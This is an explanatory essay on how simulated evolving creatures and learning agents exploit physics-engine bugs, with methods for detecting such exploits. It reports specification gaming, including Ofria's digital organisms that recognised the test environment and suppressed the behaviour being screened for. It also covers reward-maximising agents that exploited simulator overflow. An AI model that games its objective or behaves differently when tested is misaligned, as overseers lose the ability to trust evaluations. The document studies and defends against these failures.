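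The biologist Thomas Ray used the same version of MathEngine but chose the parents by eye, looking for interesting movement rather than distance. Taylor and Massey report that some of the creatures he selected had body parts that flew apart at times but always came back to their proper places. He rejected creatures whose errors the engine could not recover from. Joint errors were therefore part of what he selected for.

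### What later replications report

In the next decade, several researchers rebuilt Sims's system with ODE. They wrote about stability far more often than about creatures that benefited from an error.

Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, bred walkers in 15 runs and report no exploit. All but one run produced a useful way of moving. A motor could apply at most 4 N (described in the paper as a torque limit) and turn a joint at no more than 4 radians per second. With a time step of 0.01 s, a joint could turn by at most 0.04 radians per step, which opens a gap of only 0.12 mm at the joint of a 0.3 m limb. Unlike Taylor and Massey's springs, each motor had a target speed, and the solver found the torque needed to reach it, up to the limit.

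Limb mass was 0.8 × tanh(volume), which levels off, so no limb could weigh more than 0.8 kg, but the formula sets no minimum. A limb with a volume of 0.01 would weigh 0.008 kg, a hundredth of the maximum, so only the limits on limb size could have ruled out the bad mass ratio in the table.

Some of the creatures were "bouncers", which oscillated one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. As described, they resemble Sims's twitching swimmers. Miconi and Channon considered the bouncers efficient because the propelling part completed exactly one cycle during each jump. A good jumper would also need that timing in exact mechanics, and Miconi and Channon give no energy figures that would show whether the bouncers gained energy from errors in the physics engine.

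Miconi (2007) writes in his doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere*, that integration errors sometimes accumulate, so that bodies gain energy, accelerate without bound or explode at the joints, and that evolution "will gladly exploit" such behaviour. After long trial and error he found settings that kept the simulation stable, and from then on he saw no troublesome case of evolution exploiting unphysical behaviour. His wording implies that he had seen such cases earlier, but he describes none of them. The paper with Channon uses the same settings, so its runs probably came after the tuning, and their good behaviour is little evidence of what happened before it.

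The two settings that mattered most were ODE's error reduction parameter, the share of a joint gap that the engine corrects per step, and its constraint force mixing, which lets a joint give way in proportion to the force on it. Miconi set the first to 0.015, against ODE's default of 0.2, and the second to 0.01, at least a thousand times the default. At a step of 0.01 s, these values make a joint act like a spring of 150 N/m with a damper of 98.5 N·s/m. If they applied to the joints in his creatures, as ODE's global settings normally do, a limb of 0.8 kg hanging from a joint would stretch it by about 5 cm, and a gap would take about 0.7 s to shrink to a third. The damper is more than four times as strong as needed to stop such a limb from bouncing on its joint. Miconi's stable creatures were therefore rather loosely connected, and their joints absorbed energy from sudden movements.

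Miconi also reports that Nicolas Chaumont and his colleagues, who used ODE too, had to adjust their simulation and fitness function extensively because of the engine's inaccuracies. *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, by Chaumont, Egli and Adami, mentions only one such precaution, which was to give each hinge a single direction of movement "to ensure a maximum of stability". Their creatures evolved to throw a block as far as possible. One, which they call the acrobat, stood on its block, began with a violent jerk, somersaulted and let go at the highest point. The paper attributes the throw to the conversion of angular into forward momentum and reports no exploit.

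Joint errors can add energy to a throw in a way that they cannot in walking. A joint normally removes the speed that it adds when correcting a gap, but it cannot do this if it releases the projectile in the next step. If the engine corrects a fifth of a 1 cm error with a step of 0.01 s, the projectile could leave with up to 0.2 m/s that no muscle supplied. That is little compared with the speed of a good throw, though a larger error would add proportionally more.

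Peter Krčah also simulated his creatures with ODE, according to *Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007). His *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) compared ways of breeding walkers, swimmers, jumpers and light-followers. He set a winning score for each task, ran each variant 30 times, and counted how many tests each run needed to reach that score, up to a limit of 30,000. His slides on the work mention neither exploding creatures nor limits on force or speed. In such a comparison, a creature that reached the winning score through an engine error would count as a success for the breeding method.

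## Why selection finds these errors, and how far it must

Miconi saw no troublesome exploit once he had tuned ODE. Sims nevertheless wrote that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find energy leaks, and Taylor and Massey expected nearly the same of any engine's weaknesses. Sims gave no argument for the word, but four premises would support it:

1. The engine has states in which spurious energy appears.
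2. Some genome that the program can produce builds a creature that reaches such a state.
3. At that stage of the run, the extra energy earns more than ordinary movement does.
4. The fitness function counts what the extra energy achieves.

If all four hold, creatures that use the error leave more offspring than their rivals, and the error spreads through the population. The run must also test enough creatures to find the error. Sims used the same population size and survival rate as Taylor and Massey, so in either system a run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different creatures. If one random creature in 10,000 triggered an error, a run of that length would have a 91% chance of containing at least one such creature. If only one in a million did, the chance would be 2.4%.

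Real runs do not sample creatures at random, and they are more likely to find an error when creatures that almost trigger it already score better, because selection then keeps their mutated descendants close to it. Runs are less likely to find an error when the population has settled on one kind of body and the program keeps testing near copies of it.

### Damping and small leaks

Every engine makes small errors, and a creature can benefit from them even when drag and friction remove more energy than the errors add. In the earlier example of a limb that swings once a second in water, explicit Euler removes slightly less energy than exact mechanics would. The limb still slows down, but its muscle has less energy to replace, so the creature can swim a little faster for the same effort.

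The leak also grows with the square of the frequency. A mutation that makes the swing 10% faster increases the leak by 21%, and further such mutations bring the frequency closer to the point where the leak exceeds the drag. Damping invalidates this argument only if the total error is negative in every state a creature can reach, as it is for springs under implicit Euler.

### Weak or slow actuators

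Limits on the actuators are a stronger objection, because the researcher sets them. For example, Miconi and Channon's cap of 4 radians per second kept the gaps at their creatures' joints tiny.

But creatures also get speed from other sources. A creature that falls 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s however weak its muscles are, and in 0.01 s its foot can sink 4.4 cm before the engine registers the contact. Speeds add up along a limb, so the last part of a chain of four joints, each turning at 4 radians per second, can turn at 16 radians per second. A weak actuator can also build up a strong swing by pushing in time with it. If a muscle adds 0.1 J per swing and the limb loses a tenth of its energy per swing, the limb ends up with 1 J. To keep creatures out of a faulty state, a limit has to apply to the speed of their parts, whatever moves them.

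### Rivals that move honestly

A physics error gives the greatest advantage early in a run, before creatures have evolved other effective ways to move. If the best of 300 randomly generated walkers crawls 0.2 m in a ten-second test, a creature that an error throws 1 m scores five times as high, but the same throw would lose to a walker that covers 5 m. Sims reported that an interbreeding population often converged on one kind of creature, while separate runs arrived at completely different ways of moving. A run may therefore settle on a legitimate paddling motion before any creature encounters the error, and end without exploiting it, even if the next run finds the error in the first ten generations.

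However, selection can favor small leaks more easily once the population has converged. When the creatures are near copies whose scores differ by 1%, a leak that adds 0.5% to a creature's score can move it into the top fifth. A deterministic program gives the same creature the same score every time, so no measurement noise hides such a small difference.

Repairing one fault can also lead selection to exploit another. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for arrangements of carbon atoms with as little energy as possible. Physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, but the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, then ended the collaboration when the next search found another arrangement with very low energy that broke a different physical law.

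### Creatures that the program discards

Taylor and Massey aborted the tests of creatures that exploded, so creatures with the largest errors earned no score. But a filter removes only the creatures that meet its criterion. If a program discards every creature with a part faster than 20 m/s, a creature that reaches 19 m/s by gaining energy from a physics error passes and probably wins.

Charles Ofria met a harder version of this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop their copying rate from improving, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents, but the rates still rose. As Lehman and colleagues recount, organisms had evolved that recognised the test environment by its unchanging inputs and did not copy themselves there. When Ofria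 randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Ofria's organisms were not physical simulations, but his filter affected them as a maximum speed would affect a simulated swimmer, by adding another condition they had to meet to survive.

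A score that seems stricter can increase the reward for energy gained from engine errors. Sims suggested in 1994 that future work might divide the distance a creature travels by the energy it consumes. A swimmer that covers 5 m with 10 J of muscle work would score 0.5 m per joule. If an engine error supplied half of that energy, its muscles would do only 5 J of work over the same distance, and its score would double to 1 m per joule.

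### Errors that average to zero

Many numerical errors have no consistent sign. In the earlier example of a ball landing on a contact spring, some landings gained energy and others lost it, depending on when in the time step the ball touched the surface. Such errors do not necessarily cancel out over a long test.

Suppose a walker's foot lands 40 times in a test, and each landing adds or removes 0.1 J with equal probability. If the landings are irregularly timed, the total is typically within about 0.6 J of zero, but the luckiest of 300 such creatures will gain about 1.8 J. If every test starts from the same state, that creature gains the same energy each time the program tests its genome, so selection favors the gain as it would a real advantage.

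A creature whose stride lasts a whole number of time steps repeats the same error at every landing, so it gains or loses 4 J over the test. The creatures that lose energy leave few offspring. After some generations, most of the population may land at moments when the error adds energy, although the engine's average error over all possible landings is still zero.

The rhythm has to be very precise. If a stride lasts 25.1 steps instead of 25, the landing shifts by a tenth of a step each time. Over 40 strides it passes through every point in a step four times, and the gains cancel. A simple oscillator in the controller would rarely hit the right period by chance. Sims's land creatures could keep time better because their contact sensors responded when the engine registered a touch. A controller that pushed off a fixed number of steps after each touch would start every jump at the beginning of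 a step, so jumps of equal length would end at the same point in a step. Nobody has reported a creature that did this.

Programs that plan with a learned model of physics show the same preference for favourable errors. Such a program predicts the results of many possible plans and carries out the one with the best prediction. Mishra and colleagues (2017) found that the chosen plans tended to run through the parts of the environment that the model predicted least accurately, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna began in 2018. This can happen even if the model doesn't overestimate results on average, because the planner picks from the plans whose results the model does overestimate.

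### What an evolving body adds

When the body evolves along with the controller, the time step has to suit every part a genome can describe, rather than one known body. If each side of a block can vary from 5 to 50 cm, its mass can vary a thousandfold. On springs of equal stiffness, the lightest block then oscillates about 32 times as fast as the heaviest. A time step that gives 100 steps per oscillation for the heaviest block gives just over three for the lightest, which is at the edge of stability for semi-implicit Euler.

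Size is one of several such routes, which are available to mutations of the body but not of the controller. A mutation can also put a light part between two heavy ones, where the joint solver converges slowly. In the simulator that Cheney used, removing cells lengthened the time step.

The body and controller can also evolve in ways that make each other's errors useful. A twitch too fast to move a large limb becomes effective if a later mutation shrinks the limb. A still faster twitch then becomes useful, followed by a still smaller limb. If the body is fixed, evolution can speed up the twitch but cannot shrink the limb.

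But a larger range of bodies also contains more ways to move without exploiting a fault. The share of genomes that reach a fault can therefore fall as the range grows, which makes the fault harder to find. Some of the strangest bodies also don't depend on the engine's errors. David Ha (2018) let a learning program change its agent's body as well as its behaviour, and the agent ended up with extremely long legs that let it reach its goal by falling forward. Like Sims's tall creatures, it used the height it started with.

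### Trained agents with fixed bodies

Evolution can exploit a physics engine without changing the body. In the video game NERO, players bred controllers for robot soldiers whose bodies did not evolve. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls, because of a little-known bug in the Torque engine. "Consistently" is one of the few hints in their collection about how often a fault turned up. A 50 kg robot that climbs a 2 m wall gains 980 J of potential energy, but Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the bug supplied this energy or only gave the robot an impossible grip while its motors supplied it.

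A simulated walker by the video maker Code Bullet (2019) slid along the ground with its legs hooked together. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use it as their example of a simulator bug. *Specification Gaming Examples* adds that the two-dimensional engine Box2D let one leg enter the other, and that "phantom forces" then moved the body. Such forces could arise if the engine kept pushing the legs apart while the joints held them in place, and friction with the ground could then turn the forces into movement along it.

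Other agents, such as those in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game (2019), learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a controller after its trials so that it earns more reward. Hiders tried to keep out of sight while seekers tried to find them, and both could move boxes and ramps. Some hiders used the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area. Some seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward.

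The seekers also "surfed" on boxes, which needs no numerical error. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and it could grab a box while standing on it. A person pulling a box forward while standing on it would push it backward just as hard with their feet. The agent's force caused no backward push on the box, so the two moved off together. The engine may have computed this correctly from a model that let agents push against nothing, and the energy came from the force the agent applied, which was part of the model.

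In 2021 Zhang and colleagues studied how much automatically tuning the settings could improve model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict a body's motion and plans with the predictions. One test body was the Half Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner simulated in MuJoCo. The tuned program pursued the reward for forward speed until the simulation failed with an overflow, meaning a number became too large for the computer to represent. The short entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* does not explain which calculation went wrong or how the body got so fast.

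Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong task where a poorer algorithm would miss it. If so, an engine that has produced no exploits in many experiments may still contain faults that a stronger search would find. Whether an exploit is inevitable would then depend on the search algorithm and its tuning as well as on the engine, since one algorithm can be nearly certain to find a fault that another is unlikely to find.

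### How far the anecdotes reach

The best-known collection does not show how often such exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" selection. Researchers whose creatures had never exploited anything had no reason to reply. One of the 32 entries covers creatures that gained energy from engine errors, namely Sims's swimmers, his jumpers and Cheney's vibrating robots. It does not give the total number of simulators from which these three cases were drawn, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

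The people who ran the experiments helped write the paper, so there is little reason to doubt that the exploits happened. Its explanations of how the exploits worked are less certain, because each is a few sentences long and includes no measurements.

Journal papers do not show how often these exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers normally fix the bugs, publish only their final, successful experiments and leave out the surprises. A paper that reports no exploit is therefore little evidence that none occurred. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers in the field about how often they experience surprise, but this would miss exploits that nobody noticed, such as a walker that gains energy from a physics error and that researchers mistake for a good walker. A reliable estimate would need a known number of runs and an energy balance for the winner of each.

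Lists of exploits hide this weakness when they present old papers as the source. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives Sims's 1994 paper as the original source for the twitching creatures and the "clapping" ones, but that paper describes neither. It does mention creatures that reached high speeds by falling over, and it calls letting creatures find the bugs "a lazy and often amusing approach" to debugging, which suggests that Sims had already seen this happen. The list also traces the floor-penetrating robots to the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues, which does not mention them. For all three cases, the list also names the 2018 collection where the list's compilers found the story, which is the better source to consult.

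The wording has also changed. In the list, Sims's jumpers get free energy by clapping body parts together, with no mention of corners. The difference is small, but someone reconstructing the bug would look for a fault in all collisions between body parts instead of one that depended on corners.

Runs without reported exploits are weak evidence too. Even if none of Miconi and Channon's 15 walking runs contained an exploit, the true rate with their carefully tuned settings could still be as high as 18% per run at the 95% confidence level. Exploits are probably more common with untuned settings, since Lehman and colleagues remark that even experienced researchers still see comical results when they first explore a new simulation. It is therefore reasonable to expect an exploit in an untuned engine with few limits on the body, but the evidence does not show that every run produces one or that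 every error is large enough to matter.

### Faulty engine or faulty score

Lehman and colleagues classify Sims's falling creatures as a case of misspecified fitness functions and his twitching swimmers as "unintended debugging", in which the search finds and exploits an unknown fault in software or hardware. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes both as specification gaming, which it defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also applies the term to simulated robots that exploit bugs to move in impossible ways.

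Krakovna and colleagues justify the wider category by counting the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task, so a designer who wrongly assumes that the simulator obeys mechanics has specified the wrong task. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction" and expect it outside simulators too, for example in a traffic system whose designers assumed that the routing software had no bugs.

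The narrower categories are more useful to someone repairing a system for evolving creatures. They can be separated by considering what would happen if exact mechanics replaced the engine while the creature and the fitness function stayed the same. A falling tower would keep its score, so the fitness function needs changing, while a twitching swimmer would lose its unrealistic speed, so the engine needs changing.

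Some failures involve both faulty physics and a misspecified fitness function. Lehman and colleagues list Punch's carbon atoms under misspecified fitness, but an accurate physics model would have given atoms at a single point an enormous energy and a very poor score. The physics model was the fitness function, so the fault was in both. In another case from Krakovna's list, Jesús Higueras (2015) scored creatures by their average height to make them stick to a ceiling, and one used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. A better engine would have kept it inside, and a score that checked for contact with the ceiling would have given it nothing.

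In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the control software for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that these solutions created a force so large that its value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the solution got a perfect score.

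(The title of the anecdote blames floating-point overflow, but under the usual standard a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity. Integers are the numbers that roll over. A program that converts an oversized floating-point number to an integer can get zero on some machines, which would explain both descriptions.)

The aircraft gains no energy in this case. Suppose it weighs 20 tonnes and lands at 60 m/s, with 36 MJ of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 100 m takes an average force of 360 kN. If the simulator used the false zero to calculate the motion, the aircraft would not slow down. It would keep its 36 MJ, and an energy balance would show no error unless someone separately calculated how much energy that much pressure should have removed. If the zero affected only the recorded stresses, the aircraft stopped correctly. Lehman and colleagues do not say which happened.

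In both versions, the solution got its score from a numerical error in the simulator, as Sims's swimmers did. The first of the four premises is therefore too narrow to explain such exploits in general. Selection favours any state in which the engine's error raises the score, and the error usually takes the form of spurious energy only because most creatures are scored on movement. Feldt then proposed using evolution to find bugs and unusual behaviour in software, and later researchers counted this among the early work behind search-based software engineering.

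## Detecting the errors and screening out the creatures that use them

Feldt suspected his simulator because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once on a problem he had expected to be hard. Exploits in evolved creatures tend to show up in similar ways, through a sudden jump in the best score, an implausible speed, or a limb that shakes very fast. All of these can also occur without an exploit, so they are reasons to test a creature but not yet to discard it.

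### First signs

Speed is the easiest to check, because mechanics sets a limit. If the actuators of a creature of mass *M* have done work *W* so far, and its centre of mass can drop by a height *H*, its centre of mass cannot move faster than √(2W/M + 2gH). For a 2 kg creature with 20 J of actuator work and a drop of 0.5 m, the limit is 5.5 m/s. Single parts can exceed this limit without any physics error. For example, a 0.1 kg foot would move at 20 m/s if all 20 J went into it.

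*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) applies the same idea to loose objects. Its detector, SimuGuard, compares a body's speed with the speed of free fall from the highest starting point in the scene. In several test scenes, bodies slid off their supports and fell at more than 40 m/s. A fixed speed limit would have raised a false alarm, but SimuGuard flagged nothing because the ratio of the bodies' speed to free-fall speed was 1. It flagged one scene, in the engine PhysX, where two cubes overlapped and the engine removed the overlap in a single step.

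A jump in the best score is weaker evidence that a creature is using an error, because a lineage that evolves a new gait can also double its score in a generation. The researcher therefore has to watch the creature. Krčah did not know that his record jumpers were poles that toppled over until he watched them.

Ordinary video can hide the fastest shaking. At 30 frames a second and a time step of 1/300 s, the video shows only every tenth step. A limb that reverses at every step is at the same point of its cycle in every frame, so it appears still and the creature seems to glide. Drawing every physics step in slow motion reveals the shaking, as does counting how often each joint reverses.

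Software is not yet a good substitute for a person watching for physics errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 1,000 video clips, mostly of games, half of which showed physics failures. The best automatic method, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better. But 40% of the failures were plain violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering over a street, and a small energy error in a walking creature is much harder to spot.

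### Replaying with a shorter time step

If a movement depends on the size of the time step, shortening the step should weaken it. The test takes four stages:

1. Replay the creature several times with nothing changed and note how much its score varies.
2. Halve the time step and replay it, keeping everything else the same in simulated time.
3. Halve the step again and replay it.
4. Compare the changes in score with the variation found in the first stage.

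The first stage matters because many engines are not deterministic. Parallel threads can add up contact forces in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A solver that starts from old impulses can also reuse those of the previous creature if the program does not clear them. After a few impacts, a difference in the last digit can change the creature's stride, and a creature that covered 5 m in its test may fall over on replay. If ten unchanged replays give 4.6 to 5.2 m, a result of 4.5 m at half the time step is not evidence that the creature relies on an error, but a result of 2 m would be.

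The second stage is easy to get wrong because a smaller time step can also change how a creature's muscles and joints behave. Sims's controllers updated twice per physics step, so halving the step would also have doubled the rate at which muscles could switch. With Miconi's two ODE settings, a joint behaves like a spring of 150 N/m at a step of 0.01 s, but the same settings give 300 N/m at 0.005 s. To keep the joint's stiffness the same, the researcher has to recalculate both settings for the new step.

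The table shows how much of its energy an undamped 5 Hz swing has after one second. Exact mechanics gives 100% throughout.

| Time step | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 s | about 2,600% | 95–106% | 4% |
| 1/600 s | about 520% | 97–103% | 19% |
| 1/1200 s | about 230% | 99–101% | 44% |

Under explicit Euler, each halving of the step reduces the growth factor to roughly its square root.

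A swimmer's speed changes less regularly, because drag removes some of the energy that the error adds. Suppose drag removes a limb's energy at a rate of 4 per second, slightly faster than explicit Euler adds it at a step of 1/300 s. A muscle that pushes in time with the swing then makes the limb swing about 5.6 times as wide as it should at the original step, 1.7 times at half the step and 1.3 times at a quarter. If the swimmer's speed is proportional to the width of its strokes and should be 0.20 m/s, the three runs give about 1.13, 0.34 and 0.25 m/s. A gait that doesn't exploit the error might give 0.210, 0.205 and 0.2025 m/s, settling towards a steady speed as each change is half the size of the one before.

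Implicit engines tend to lose energy instead of gaining it. *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (2026) reports large losses of energy and angular momentum under implicit Euler and BDF2, another implicit method, at a step of 1/30 s. In such an engine, a creature that doesn't exploit errors usually moves better when the step is shortened, so a drop in score is even more suspicious.

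Replaying a simulation with shorter time steps cannot reveal a fault that does not depend on the step size, such as a bad friction rule. It can also mislead when parts overlap from the start, because a shorter step may throw them apart faster.

False alarms come mostly from the controller. Evolution tuned it at the original time step, so a gait that depends on precise landings may fail at another time step even if it never gained energy from the engine. A lower score doesn't prove that the creature used an error, and the researcher should check whether it still walks, only more slowly, or falls over. The effect of changing a setting may also be irregular. When Tsounis and colleagues varied the stiffness of the constraints in MuJoCo's GPU version, the medium stiffness added the most energy. Testing at two or three shorter time steps is therefore safer than testing at one.

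### Balancing the energy at every step

The energy balance can detect spurious energy directly if the program records its terms at every step, but some formulas for work introduce errors of their own. Suppose an actuator pushes a 1 kg part with 10 N for one step of 0.01 s, and the part speeds up from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s. Its kinetic energy rises by 0.105 J. Multiplying the force by the distance the engine moved the part gives 0.110 J under semi-implicit Euler and 0.100 J under explicit Euler. With either method, the error of 0.005 J has the same sign whether the actuator speeds the part up or brakes it, so 1,000 steps at full force would produce a false residual of 5 J. Multiplying each force by the time step and by the average of the velocities before and after the step avoids this error. For a part that does not rotate, these amounts add up exactly to the change in kinetic energy.

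Researchers can use the same formula to find which force supplied the energy. In the earlier example, a 1 kg ball landed on a contact spring at 1 m/s and left at 1.175 m/s. In the first step of contact, the spring delivered an upward impulse of 1.35 N·s while the ball moved downward at an average of 0.325 m/s, which removed 0.44 J. In the second step, it delivered 0.825 N·s while the ball moved upward at an average of 0.76 m/s, which added 0.63 J. A passive contact may store energy and return it, but the total it supplies over an impact should never be positive. Here the total is +0.19 J, so the error is in the contact, not the joints or the water.

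Separate totals also help when an engine has strong numerical damping, because the damping can remove more energy than a faulty contact adds. The overall residual is then negative even though the creature is exploiting the contact.

The energy balance can miss errors in drag. In the earlier example, a thin part's velocity reverses at every step because the engine overestimates the drag. With a drag coefficient of 1 N·s/m and a muscle force of 0.1 N, the part moves at 0.9 m/s in alternating directions. Its average velocity over each step is zero, so by the formula above neither the drag nor the muscle does any work, and the energy balance shows no error. By the drag law, however, a part moving at 0.9 m/s loses 0.81 J per second, while a muscle of that strength could steadily supply at most 0.01 J per second. The researcher should therefore calculate drag losses from the drag law and the part's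 speed instead of using the engine's figure.

No engine balances energy perfectly. *GAUGE* (2026) compares Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with measurements of real objects. In its pendulum test, every engine built up an energy error over a longer run, with energy-loss scores from −0.041 to 0.034, where a negative score means a gain. A researcher can set a sensible tolerance by running passive bodies in the same engine at the same time step and seeing how large the residual gets. Because energy can rise and fall within a swing even under semi-implicit Euler, the researcher should judge the balance over whole strides, not single time steps.

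An energy balance misses errors that change only momentum, so a second check should compare changes in the body's momentum with the impulses from gravity, ground and water. The energy balance also does not flag energy that the model itself supplies, such as the energy from the force that OpenAI's agents applied to themselves. Most of its false alarms occur when the calculation omits a term, such as the potential energy of the compressed contact springs under the feet.

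*PhysCodeBench* takes a similar approach for simulated scenes. Its checks use every object's position and velocity, read from the engine at every step, rather than rendered video. They test whether a falling object's acceleration is within 5% of *g* and whether objects still overlap by more than a tolerance.

### Switching the actuators off

The actuator-off test suggested earlier for the Jitters works for any creature. The researcher lets the creature reach its normal gait, sets every actuator's torque to zero, and tracks its total energy, which should only fall.

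Setting the command to zero is not enough to switch off a creature's muscles, because a motor that pulls a joint toward a target angle acts as a spring and keeps pushing if the program only freezes the target. In a soft robot, the researcher should hold the cells at their current volume, because returning them to their resting volume would do work. The test has to measure total energy, since a creature that topples after its muscles stop will speed up even without a physics error. Repeating the test from several points in the stride also helps, because the error may occur only in a particular pose.

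The test fails to catch any creature that needs its muscles to exploit the error. A creature with the thin reversing part, for example, passes because it slows down as soon as its muscle stops.

The test can also cause the error it is meant to detect. In the earlier example of a light part between two heavy ones, a solver that reused old impulses gave the parts 2.5 J when a muscle stopped pushing. This engine fault is real, but the creature may never have triggered it in its normal gait. Lowering the torque to zero over ten or twenty steps makes this false alarm less likely.

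### Running the creature in a second engine

An error in one engine's code should disappear in an engine with different code, so a researcher can test a creature by running it in a second engine. The researcher copies the body, masses, joint limits and friction, runs the controller at the same rate, and compares broad results such as distance per stride rather than exact paths, which diverge after a few impacts even when both simulations are sound. The second engine should use a different method for contacts and joints, because engines that use the same solver may share its faults.

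The overlapping cubes that SimuGuard flagged are the best example of the test working. PhysX threw them into motion in one step. In Rigid IPC, a simulator designed to keep bodies from ever overlapping, the same cubes came to rest and no body exceeded 3.04 m/s. MuJoCo showed no error either.

But engines also give different results for ordinary objects that did not evolve to exploit them. *RFW-W* (2026) reports drop tests on 2,257 objects in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, with each object dropped from three heights and in five orientations. All four engines gave the same pass or fail result, based on shared limits for displacement, rotation and penetration, for 80.77% of the objects. MuJoCo and Genesis matched most often, on 94.20%.

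When two engines disagree, the second may be the one at fault. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes "ghost forces" that build up in position-based dynamics, the family of methods that includes XPBD, because it does not conserve momentum. In two of the seven tests, though, MuJoCo made large errors in rotation because its mesh contacts produced unstable forces between a model rabbit and the ground. *GAUGE* found no engine best across rigid bodies, cloth and soft solids. A third engine or the other tests can help settle a disagreement.

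The most independent check is to build the creature. Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, evolved flat robots made of springs and built one design from printed parts and metal springs that lengthen when heated. In simulation it moved 0.6 body lengths in five cycles, and the real robot moved 0.8. When they replaced one of its two motors with a passive spring, the robot stopped travelling. With 9 g added at the front, it moved backward. The movement therefore came from the motors and the design, but this was one robot, chosen partly because it was easy to build.

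### Taylor and Massey's safeguards

All these tests examine one creature at a time, but Taylor and Massey needed checks that ran during breeding. MathEngine printed warnings when its calculations were close to failing. Their program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test if the count passed a threshold. It also checked throughout each test for signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities, and stopped the test at once if it found any. Taylor and Massey don't report the threshold for warnings or for velocity. Based on their experience with several engines, they thought any such system would probably need some checks like these.

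Counting the engine's warnings takes almost no computation and can catch a creature before it explodes, but it finds only errors that the engine detects. Explicit Euler adds energy to a swinging limb without triggering a warning, so a twitching swimmer like Sims's might have produced none.

The guards also had to act early because, to save time, the program stopped weak creatures halfway through their tests. It stopped any creature that had by then covered less than a fifth of the full-test distance of the weakest creature in the previous generation's top fifth. If creatures that exploit an error fill the top fifth and the weakest of them travels 30 m, every creature in the next generation must cover 6 m by the halfway point. The program would then stop a swimmer that doesn't exploit the error and can cover only 5 m in the whole test.

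### Testing the engine without creatures

A researcher can also search an engine for faults before evolving creatures in it. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, did this by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of altered inputs to provoke errors. They tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Stanford's Nimble, each on colliding balls and on one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a chain of rods. They ran 10,000 inputs for each pairing of engine and scene, and 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs, about 7%, led to errors.

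PhyFu looks for errors with two checks, neither of which measures energy. The first tests whether two different starting states lead to the same final state under the same outside forces, which should not happen. The second tests gradients, which a learning program uses to work out how to change its inputs to get a better result. In more than half of the 5,932 cases, the gradient pointed in the wrong direction. This error cannot speed up a creature bred only on its score, because that kind of breeding does not use gradients. Another 341 cases fitted none of PhyFu's error patterns, and Xiao and colleagues count them as possible false alarms.

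Some of the faults could help a creature. When several objects collided at the same moment, Nimble applied each impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. Brax handled contacts only at the end of each step. When they wrote their paper, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two.

Like breeding, PhyFu's search is guided by earlier results. It gives priority to starting states that are far from any that ran without error. This raised the number of errors found by between 13% and 195%. Some of the largest gains were for errors that needed several objects to collide at once, which an undirected search rarely finds.

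PhyFu's assumptions exclude most evolved creatures. It requires motion without friction or chaos, but walkers need friction. Strong drag would also cause false alarms, because two swimmers that start at different speeds both end up nearly at rest. PhyFu varies how a scene starts but not the bodies in it, so it would not reveal that an engine fails when a light neck joins a heavy head and trunk.

Xiao and colleagues also considered comparing engines but decided against it. Engines may use different models of the same elastic material, and implicit Euler damps motion where semi-implicit Euler does not, so a difference between two engines' results is not necessarily caused by a bug.

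Later work has not produced a standard test. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that fuzzing of this kind misses failures that arise when an engine interacts with the rest of a program, so they turned to video. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, covers fuzzers such as RoboFuzz and PHYS-FUZZ, but these look mainly for faults in the robot's own software, such as navigation that leads to collisions. The 2026 tools described above check an engine's output against conservation laws, real measurements, free fall or other engines. Their test objects were not bred for speed, so a clean result is only weak evidence about which errors evolution might find.

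### Screening in recent studies

Strgar and colleagues evolved robots on a far larger scale than Sims, with 10,000 robots over 1,000 generations, or about ten million designs per run. Each robot also learned to move during 35 rounds of training. The program discarded a robot if its score in any round was infinite or not a valid number. It also discarded robots whose scores changed sharply from one round to the next, because such jumps usually came from unstable motion that could produce "large, artificial body displacement scores".

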